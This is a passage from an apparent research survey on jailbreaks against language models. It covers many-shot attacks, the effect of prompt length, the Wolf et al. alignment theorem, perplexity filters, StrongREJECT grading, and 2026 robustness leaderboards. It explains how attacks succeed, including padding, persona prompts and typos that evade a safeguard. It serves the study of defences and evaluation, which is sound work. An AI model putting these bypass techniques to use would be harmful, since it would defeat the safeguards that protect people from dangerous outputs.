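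Ackerman and Panickssery reached a more hopeful result a year later. (Panickssery had also worked on the original study.) They confirmed that Llama-3.1-8B followed a power law and combined two defences. The first, input sanitisation, strips the model's official turn markers from the user's input, so an attacker can only imitate them. For the second, they fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that end in a refusal.

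On the insult test with 48 examples, two language-model graders rated only 3% and 4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 97% and 100% after fine-tuning. The fitted slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer helped the attacker. The fine-tuned model did not refuse harmless requests more often, and it could still learn a new task from examples.

The improvement was less complete on one set of harmful questions, where the slope flattened but stayed negative. Extrapolating from that slope, Ackerman and Panickssery expect jailbreaks to return at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They could not test this because it is four times their model's context window.

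Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier results to the imitation markers in their training data, and say that without these the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The number of examples in each attack may also matter. Their training attacks contained 8 to 65 examples, and their test attacks no more than 48. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested on up to three times as many, which is a harder test of whether a defence carries over to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery also suspect that input sanitisation looked good partly because such a small model had trouble recognising the imitation markers as turns in a conversation.

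Defences can also add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences against a 205-example attack asking for deceptive content. ICD cut the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, which is consistent with the Bayesian arithmetic. Plain-language warnings before and after the user's message cut it to 2%, but the study did not measure how much the warnings interfere with ordinary use.

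*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) makes a single safe example much more effective by placing it at the end of the prompt. The method substantially lowers attack success on both open models and models accessed through an API, with little loss of usefulness or increase in running time. The simple equation cannot explain this result, since it ignores the order of the examples and predicts that hundreds of harmful ones would outweigh a single refusal. The paper's explanation is that harmful examples gradually move the model's internal representation of the request away from a region associated with refusal, and the safe example is meant to counteract that drift.

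### Newer models

The headline success rates for ICA and many-shot jailbreaking come from tests on 2023 models, and at least one later model resists the original format. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* retested plain ICA-style question-and-answer examples on GPT-5.4, and none of the attempts succeeded. Recasting the same harmful content as a more abstract task raised the success rate to 58%.

The paper concludes that developers have hardened frontier models against raw examples but not against a change in how the task is framed. Its result comes from one model, which is weak evidence for a claim about frontier models in general. Still, the harmful content was identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from the presentation. Mismatched generalisation would produce this difference if safety training covered the familiar question-and-answer format but not the new one.

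### Content or length

Adding examples to a prompt also makes it longer, and length alone might weaken a model's refusals. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of the examples. They selected 50 clearly harmful requests and tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

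To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples, the researchers built three sets that needed 128, 512 or 2,048 examples to fill a prompt of the same length. Success rates followed the length of the prompt much more closely than the number of examples. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. A single repeated example also worked about as well as harmful ones. On the Llama-3.1 models, even meaningless filler text worked better than harmful examples.

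All these comparisons used prompts that opened with a malicious instruction. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models resisted, although attack success rose somewhat near the maximum length. The filler therefore mostly strengthened an existing jailbreak, and the experiments do not show that padding alone is enough to break a well-trained model.

With the malicious instructions, success peaked at lengths of 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit of the context window. Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks, while the power law describes the probability of particular replies, so the results are not directly comparable.

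Safety training may explain why harmful examples did so poorly. Kim and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning and found that harmful examples made it more vulnerable while harmless ones did not, as the theory of in-context learning predicts. The tuned version was more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so harmful examples may have stopped helping the attacker because the developers had targeted them.

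On Claude 2.0, the content of the examples mattered, not just their length. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive material, a mix of examples from every other category worked as well as examples of deception, but examples from the discrimination category alone failed. Kim and colleagues found no such advantage for varied topics. They suggest that their examples, which came from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models than the freshly generated ones in the earlier study.

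Other work does find that harmless text has an effect. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) places a harmful goal inside long, innocuous material on a related theme, and concludes that context length itself is a primary cause of weaker safety. But the effect varies by model. In some cases a longer context reduced refusals without making attacks more successful, which can happen when a model stops refusing but also fails to do the task properly.

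*When Refusals Fail* (2025) found a similar complication in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools. One agent had an advertised context window of two million tokens, but its performance on both harmless and harmful tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding. Refusal rates changed unpredictably as the padding grew, except for GPT-5's, which was very high and did not fall.

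Length can also weaken a defence that sits in the prompt. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested this by inserting text from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, between a protective system prompt and a jailbreak. The system prompt helped less as the inserted text grew longer, until the model did worse than it did with the same text and no system prompt. Defences that altered the model's activations at every token remained effective across the lengths tested. Lu and colleagues' activation capping works in a similar way, but the experiment did not include it.

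The length effect is probably small for persona prompts, and their content is likely to matter more. When Kim and colleagues filled the context with ordinary prose, the models were typically weakest at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, many times the length of an average handwritten jailbreak.

Safety filters, the component that certificates usually cover, can start to fail at shorter lengths. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 filters on harmful passages surrounded by harmless text. WildGuard-7B caught 86% of the harmful inputs at the shortest length, 76% at 1,000 tokens, 14% at 4,000 and less than 0.1% at 32,000. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 69% over the same range. The researchers attribute the decline partly to the harmful passage becoming a smaller share of the input and partly to length itself. A persona prompt of 934 tokens is already close to the 1,000-token length at which WildGuard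 missed about a quarter of harmful inputs.

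## Length and naturalness

Chen and colleagues describe expertise-based attacks as natural and typically lengthy, but they measure neither property. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a prompt's length doesn't determine whether it reads naturally.

### How long handwritten jailbreaks are

Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as long as the ordinary prompts they collected, which puts the average ordinary prompt at roughly 370 tokens. Most of those ordinary prompts came from websites where people publish prompts for others to reuse, so they are probably more elaborate than everyday questions to a chatbot. Handwritten jailbreaks are therefore much longer than a bare request but only moderately longer than other published prompts. A defence that rejected every input above a few hundred tokens would probably block many legitimate prompts too.

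Prompt lengths vary widely around the average. Among the 11 largest clusters of near-copies, the mean length ranges from 328 tokens, for the "Anarchy" prompts, to 1,122. Even 328 tokens is sixteen times the length of a standard GCG suffix.

Some of the spread in length depends on the technique. Feng and colleagues counted the sentences in templates of each type and the slots left for the harmful request. Dividing sentences by slots gives a rough length per template of about 7 sentences for text continuation, 16 for character role-play and 31 for the "superior model" pattern. These are estimates, because some templates may have several slots or none. Still, the difference between role-play and text continuation makes sense, since describing a character and its rules takes more room than asking the model to continue a paragraph.

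Jailbreaks also grew longer during 2023. Shen and colleagues found that length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with better security features. Writers may have needed longer prompts to get past the new safeguards. But posting also shifted towards websites over the same period, so a change in who was writing, and where, could explain part of the growth. Two large clusters of jailbreaks that appeared only on the website FlowGPT, both after May 2023, average 588 and 1,050 tokens.

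Short handwritten jailbreaks can also work. *Jailbroken* tests an agreeable opening that takes only a brief instruction, and in Chen and colleagues' example, a few plain words misled the detector. Additions this small could fall within a certified radius of twenty tokens. "Typically lengthy" still fairly describes the jailbreaks people shared in 2023.

### A theorem about prompt length

A longer prompt has room for more instructions and gives the model more evidence about what kind of text it is supposed to continue. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, base a theorem on the second idea.

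They start by assuming that every sentence has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. Let $B_P(s)$ be the expected score of the next sentence that a model $P$ writes after the prompt $s$. They then write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ ,$$

where $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $P_-$ before any prompt. In an aligned model, $\alpha$ is very small. The theorem needs three assumptions:

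- The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
- After every possible prompt, the expected score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$.
- The components remain distinguishable. In text that $P_-$ generates, each further sentence favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by an average log-ratio of more than $\beta$, however long the text already is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_-}\!\left[\log \frac{P_-(s_{n+1}\mid s_1 \ldots s_n)}{P_+(s_{n+1}\mid s_1 \ldots s_n)}\right] > \beta .$$

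Under these assumptions, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. A sufficient length, counted in sentences, is

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

The proof follows how a prompt changes the weights. After a prompt $s$, the weight on $P_-$ is no longer $\alpha$ but

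$$w(s) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}} .$$

The weight approaches 1 when the prompt is much more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. Suppose the attacker uses $P_-$ to generate prompts of $n$ sentences. By the third assumption, $\log\,(P_-(s)/P_+(s))$ averages more than $\beta n$ over these prompts, so at least one of them exceeds $\beta n$. For that prompt, $1 - w(s)$ is less than $e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$. The expected score of $P_-$ is at most $\gamma$ and that of $P_+$ is at most 1, which gives

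$$B_P(s) \;\le\; \gamma\, w(s) + (1 - w(s)) \;\le\; \gamma + 2\,(1 - w(s)) \;<\; \gamma + \frac{2}{\alpha}\, e^{-\beta n} .$$

Setting the last term equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula, with $\log 2$ in place of the slightly looser $\log 4$ in the published bound.

This is the same arithmetic as in the Bayesian argument for in-context attacks. Each sentence multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by about $e^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 5, making $\alpha$ a million times smaller adds fewer than three sentences to the bound.

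For the Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these values give a bound of two to seven sentences. Most of the role-play templates appear to be longer than that, so the theorem does not explain why people write hundreds of tokens. Human writers have no access to $P_-$, so they can't sample a prompt from it.

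Wolf and colleagues extend the result to several common defences. If the developer places a protective prompt before the user's message, the bound on the length of the attacker's prompt grows in proportion to the length of the protective prompt. If the developer samples $k$ answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the bound grows by only $(\log k)/\beta$ sentences. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for $P_+$, so the user has to write enough to outweigh them.

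### What the theorem leaves open

Any distribution can be split into two components, so treating a model as a mixture assumes very little. The stronger assumption is that one component behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the other at every length. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such components from a real model, so they used two models as stand-ins: Llama 2 13B chat for the well-behaved component, and a copy fine-tuned on statements showing bad behaviour for the other.

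They then gave the original chat model text written by the badly behaved copy. Its behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the length their fitted parameters implied, and a protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a model that adopts a rude tone or a political opinion might still refuse to give dangerous instructions. The theory also measures behaviour only in the next sentence, so a model that began a harmful answer and then stopped would count as an alignment failure, even though the jailbreak would not be useful.

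The theorem guarantees that some prompt of a given length works, but not that adding arbitrary text to a prompt makes it more effective. Extra sentences help only if they are more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. This mechanism does not explain Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless examples sometimes strengthened a jailbreak as much as harmful ones did, so long prompts probably weaken refusals in more than one way.

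Wolf and colleagues also ran the experiment on a model without safety training and estimated a $\beta$ about five times smaller than for the chat model. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. In the formula, the rarity lengthens the attack, while the easier distinction shortens it.

They suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model, but a limit of two to seven sentences would rule out a great deal of ordinary use. The theorem describes what a model writes after a prompt, not whether a separate safety filter lets the prompt through. It is therefore compatible with the certificates, which cover only the filter's label.

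### Training against short attacks

Even if long attacks are more powerful, developers may not need them in adversarial training, where they generate attacks against a model and train it to refuse them. Searching for long suffixes takes a lot of time and memory, so Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied whether short ones would be enough in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*. Their main claim is that training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length proportional to $M$.

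The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot: a one-layer linear transformer that predicts a number from examples in its prompt. Each example consists of $d$ input values and a correct answer. The attacker appends $M$ further examples whose inputs it can alter by a limited amount. Fu and colleagues train the system against $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and test it against $M_{\text{test}}$. With $N$ clean examples in the prompt, they prove that the error under attack is at most a constant multiple of

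$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}.$$

Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the length of the attacks used in training keeps the bound the same. The bound also assumes that neither the training nor the test attack length grows faster than $N$, so that the altered examples do not make the system "forget" the original prompt. A handwritten jailbreak nearly forty times as long as the request inside it fits that assumption poorly.

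Fu and colleagues then tested the idea on five open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes cut attack success by at least 30% in every setting. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

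For GCG, attack success rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the theory but does not show that the square root is the right form. Many other rules in which success rises with the length of the attack and falls with the length of the attacks used in training would also produce a positive correlation. For two of the other suffix attacks, the correlation was significant on only some of the models. Another two almost always failed after training, which left little variation to explain.

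If 20-token training gives adequate protection against 120-token suffixes, the square-root rule implies that only 43-token training is needed for similar protection against 555-token ones. The study did not test suffixes that long, and the rule may not apply to handwritten jailbreaks, which are not suffixes found by search.

The study did include two attacks that use readable text. One was PAIR, and the other was DeepInception, a template that places the request inside layers of nested fiction. The figures are attack success rates after training on GCG suffixes only:

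| Attack | Model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception | Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception | Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training against gibberish gave some protection against readable prompts. PAIR's success rate fell sharply with five-token training but did not fall consistently with longer training lengths. With 100 test requests, the later changes could easily be noise. The training seems to have made the models more likely to refuse in general, but the relation between training length and attack length did not carry over to PAIR.

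The DeepInception result looks much better, but the template has a fixed wording, so a model that learns to refuse it defeats the attack. PAIR can try another wording after a refusal, as a human writer can, so it is the better guide to how this training would fare against a determined person. It still succeeded on roughly half the requests to Vicuna. Fu and colleagues suggest only that suffix attacks and other attacks may work through different mechanisms.

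### Measuring fluency

Perplexity gives "natural" a measurable meaning. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. Suppose a four-token text has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity would be 10,000.

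A perplexity filter rejects any input that scores above a threshold. Because the score is an average, the length of the prompt affects what the filter can catch. Take a 15-token request with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix whose own tokens have a perplexity of 10,000. These figures are invented, but they show the effect. The perplexity of the whole input is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{15\ln 20 + 20\ln 10{,}000}{35}\right) \approx 700 .$$

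If 555 tokens of fluent text, also with a perplexity of 20, come before the same suffix, the perplexity of the whole input falls to about 25, barely above that of clean text. A filter that scored short stretches of the prompt separately would still detect the suffix. A prompt that is fluent throughout has no unusual text for either filter to detect.

The prompts in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues are also hard for such a filter to catch. The mixture gives any text $s$ a probability of at least $\alpha P_-(s)$, so

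$$-\log P(s) \le -\log P_-(s) + \log\frac{1}{\alpha} .$$

If $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 30 and the prompt has 100 tokens, the whole model's log loss on the prompt exceeds that of the bad component that generated it by at most 0.3 per token, so its perplexity is at most 1.35 times as high. Safety training can therefore make a kind of text very rare without giving it the high perplexity of gibberish.

### Perplexity filters in practice

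Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against attackers who did not know about it. They used 50 AdvBench requests, and each in-context attack contained five invented examples. The table gives robustness, the share of requests on which the attack failed, first without the filter and then with it. MAC is another attack that finds its text by optimisation.

| Model | GCG | MAC | AutoDAN | In-context attack |
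|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0% → 72% | 0% → 24% | 4% → 52% | 66% → 66% |
| Llama-2-7B | 48% → 96% | 2% → 46% | 80% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% → 82% | 6% → 88% | 84% → 98% | 86% → 86% |

The filter stopped many of the optimised attacks but made no difference to the in-context attack. With or without the filter, the in-context attack succeeded on 17 of the 50 requests on Vicuna and seven on Llama-3. The Llama-2 result is uninformative because that model resisted every in-context attempt even without the filter.

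These results only indirectly support the claim that handwritten attacks read as natural text. Chen and colleagues report whether each attack succeeded but not how the prompts scored, so the prompts could have been close to the threshold or far below it. An in-context attack also repeats a question-and-answer format, which should become easier for a language model to predict as the prompt goes on. Persona prompts lack this repetition, and some contain invented names, blocks of capitals or pseudo-code. Most persona prompts are readable prose and would probably pass too, but the experiment did not include them.

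AutoDAN falls between human-written and machine-generated attacks, because a program modifies prompts that people wrote. The filter raised Vicuna's robustness to it from 4% to 52%, so a prompt that starts as human text can still be blocked. But the attackers in this test did not try to avoid the filter. When Chen and colleagues' improved search accounted for the filter on Llama-3, it succeeded on nearly every request. A perplexity filter mainly forces attackers to produce more natural text, which people who write jailbreaks by hand usually do anyway.

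### Fluent, familiar and harmless-looking

"Natural" can refer to several properties, which require different defences. A text is fluent if a language model assigns high probability to its words. It is familiar if it resembles the examples in a particular training set. It looks harmless if a reader or a safety filter detects nothing wrong with its content.

A plain request for help with a crime is fluent, but it does not look harmless and may be unfamiliar to a language model. Chen and colleagues passed a request to hack into a company's network through a model that repairs randomly altered text, and the model changed "hack into" to "log into". According to them, the model's training data contained mostly innocent requests, so it replaced the unusual, harmful wording with something more common. The original sentence was grammatical, and a perplexity filter probably would not have rejected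 it.

Persona prompts are often fluent and familiar. Shen and colleagues converted their prompts into numerical representations of meaning and plotted them. Most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, many of which asked ChatGPT to play a character. They conclude that detectors based on meaning would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

The same prompts often look clearly harmful, since many describe an unscrupulous character and state the harmful request openly. A reader familiar with jailbreaks would recognise most of them at once, and a good safety filter could too, however fluent the text.

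Chen and colleagues equate naturalness with high likelihood, which is a claim about fluency. Their explanation of why smoothing fails also depends on familiarity, because a jailbreak that resembles an ordinary role-play prompt gives the defence little to correct. Neither fluency nor familiarity determines whether a safety filter detects the harm. A filter that checks a whole persona prompt and labels it harmful stops the attack, even though the prompt is fluent, familiar and far too long for the certificate to cover.

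## How often human-written prompts succeed

Published success rates for jailbreaks range from almost zero to almost 100%. Some of that spread comes from real differences between models and prompts, and the rest from how researchers decide whether an attack has worked.

### Grading the answers

One paper reported that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests 43% of the time when they were translated into Scots Gaelic, and included the start of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated the attack, read the full replies and found no usable information about explosives. They found similar problems with several other published attacks, so they built StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how useful a reply would be to the attacker.

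The benchmark contains 313 harmful requests that the models refuse when asked plainly, in six categories that all the major developers prohibit. Each request has a factual answer that a person with internet access could write up within an hour, so a grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. Earlier datasets were assembled less carefully. About 5% of the instructions in AdvBench are requests for how to make a bomb, and some other datasets include questions that GPT-4 answers without any jailbreak, which inflates the measured success rate of every attack tested on them.

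StrongREJECT's grader is itself a language model. It reads the request and the reply, decides whether the model refused, and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that complies but is neither specific nor convincing. A grader that only checks for refusal phrases would count the compliant reply as a complete success.

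To find out how much this matters, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models attacked with 17 jailbreak methods. They compared nine automated graders against the median human rating, and the table shows five of them. Bias is the grader's average score minus the average human score, with both scored from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

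| Grader | Bias | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked only whether the reply is a refusal | +0.354 | −0.291 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Phrase matching overstated success by almost half the scale. Its negative correlation is arguably worse, because researchers who used it to pick the strongest jailbreak would have tended to pick a weak one. The HarmBench classifier did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, so careful grading doesn't require StrongREJECT.

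Souly and colleagues then ran 37 jailbreak methods on all 313 requests. Only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective methods used one language model to attack another, either by revising a prompt over several rounds, as PAIR does, or by rewriting the request to make it more persuasive. Most of the rest scored far below the rates reported in the papers that introduced them.

Although those averages are low, an attacker who tried every method on each request and kept the best reply would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model. The success rate of a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often someone willing to try several dozen would succeed.

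### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks reduce a model's ability to answer, which would explain why so many replies that didn't refuse were still useless. An aligned model might also reply poorly because of its safety training, so they ran two experiments in which the model had no reason to refuse.

In the first experiment, the researchers used Dolphin, an open model that its developers had trained to answer anything, so any drop in the quality of its replies under a jailbreak had to come from lost ability. In the second, they wrapped harmless multiple-choice questions in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers. The effect seemed especially strong for attacks that disguise a request in an unusual encoding.

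This loss of ability may have been temporary. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research that found the loss disappears as models become more capable. A defender who counts on jailbroken models giving bad advice is probably relying on a weakness of older models.

### The prompts of 2023

Shen and colleagues also tested how well the jailbreaks in their collection worked. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and combined each one with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts.

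| Model | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column is high because the 13 areas include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the models often helped with anyway. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak and only 89.6% with one, because some personas were so narrow that the model declined to leave its role to write a campaign email. The jailbreaks had a much clearer effect on questions the model normally refused. The average success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 5.3% to 51.7% for illegal activity and from 0.7% to 63.2% for fraud.

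Longer prompts did not work noticeably better. Across the tested jailbreaks, the rank correlation between length and success was 0.156, which could easily be chance (p = 0.257). All the prompts came from clusters that people had kept copying, so the sample probably included few very short or useless ones. Even so, the result is no evidence that writers gained much by adding text.

Five of these prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. Shen and colleagues also ran the prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The best prompt's success rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%.

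The November model refused even harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, when they came with the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The refusals suggest that this safeguard was reacting to the wording of the jailbreaks rather than the user's request. If so, changing the wording should defeat it. Random typos in 5% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%, and typos in 10% raised it to 85.7%.

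Less popular prompts were also more likely to keep working. In a sample of 129 jailbreaks from outside the large clusters, three still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November model. Widely copied prompts are easier for a developer to find and block.

Separate safety filters hardly helped in 2023. Shen and colleagues added three of them to GPT-3.5. The best, OpenAI's moderation service, cut the jailbreak prompts' success rate by only 9.1 percentage points, and the other two cut it by 3.0 and 1.9 points.

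### Four models in July 2026

Safeguards have improved much since then, but very unevenly. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, tested four leading commercial models with the same set of attacks. Timm and colleagues, who ran the tests, started from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These included role-play, fictional documents for the model to complete, claims of authority, invented examples of compliance and ways of encoding a request. The team rewrote the public prompts because developers tend to block exact copies.

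Each attack combined one main technique with various additions. The researchers assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced tester specified another 500 by hand. There were 72 harmful requests in each of five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

Timm and colleagues tested attacks in stages because running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

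| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In total, 448 attacks were universal on Grok and 249 on Gemini. Many of these attacks are similar because they draw on the same 67 techniques, so the totals don't measure the number of separate weaknesses.

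A reply counted as a success only if it was compliant and relevant and contained at least half of the harmful details on a list drawn up for that request. The researchers compared the automated graders with human labels on 600 replies. The graders counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the successes, so the number of universal jailbreaks is more likely to be too low than too high. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the instructions in the replies were accurate.

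F5 (2026), which has a commercial interest because it sells security products, reached a similar ranking. It placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its August index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

### What a dollar figure means

The report's cost model imagines an attacker who draws attacks at random, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones more thoroughly until one proves reliable. The expected cost is roughly

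$$\text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates per success},$$

with an upward correction when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other. The thorough test uses 103 requests. That is the smallest sample which accepts an attack with a true success rate of 75% at most 5% of the time, while accepting one with a rate of 85% at least 80% of the time:

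$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.10}\right)^{2} \approx 102.6 .$$

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI puts the cost of a universal jailbreak in Grok's cyber domain at $24, while the technical report estimates $206 for the attacker described above. Both figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. But the ranking of the models stayed the same at every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

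The figure for Claude and GPT is a lower bound because the search never succeeded. If a fraction $p$ of all possible attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so the test gives 95% confidence that the true fraction is no higher than that. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the result is still compatible with 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

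The same data may partly explain why the two models resisted the jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the company's service blocked them before the model wrote anything. For Claude Fable 5, the service blocked 100% of requests in every domain. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it blocked at least 80% of biological and cyber requests and at most 20% in the other domains. Gemini and Grok also blocked most biological requests, and biology was the only domain in which the random search found no universal jailbreak for any model.

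This pattern suggests that safety filters outside the model now account for much of the resistance to these prompts. They can't explain all of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted every attack in domains where its service seldom blocked the plain request. The figures also don't show how many harmless questions about chemistry or computer security a service blocks, and a filter that blocks everything in a domain would get a perfect score on this test.

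### What expertise adds

The difference between the random attacks and those an expert specified by hand is the most direct available measure of what an experienced person contributes. The raw counts understate this difference because the random set was twice as large. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, or about 12 times the rate. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%, or about 26 times the rate.

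The expert's attacks had an advantage over the random ones mainly because the expert left out unhelpful additions. FAR.AI required an even spread across the 23 main techniques, so the expert couldn't just repeat a favourite, but they could choose what to add to each one. They kept returning to a few additions that raised the success rate, while the random attacks also included many that had no effect or lowered it. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains at once.

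On Grok and Gemini, the expert's attacks and the random attacks did well in largely the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so expertise did not uncover a different kind of weakness. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither the expert's attacks nor the random ones succeeded.

All of these results come from one expert tester, and the experiment left out much of what people do when they write jailbreaks. The tester fixed all 500 attacks in advance, drawing on past experience, and did not tailor them to any of the four models. Because of the cost, Timm and colleagues excluded what they call dynamic attacks, in which the attacker studies the target's replies and revises the prompt. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

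### Attacks spread over a conversation

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with conversations, in which an attacker can respond to a refusal and adapt from one turn to the next. They did the study for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that models need protection. They tested 15 commercial models from five companies with 2,006 single prompts each, and also ran 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 attacks.

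| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

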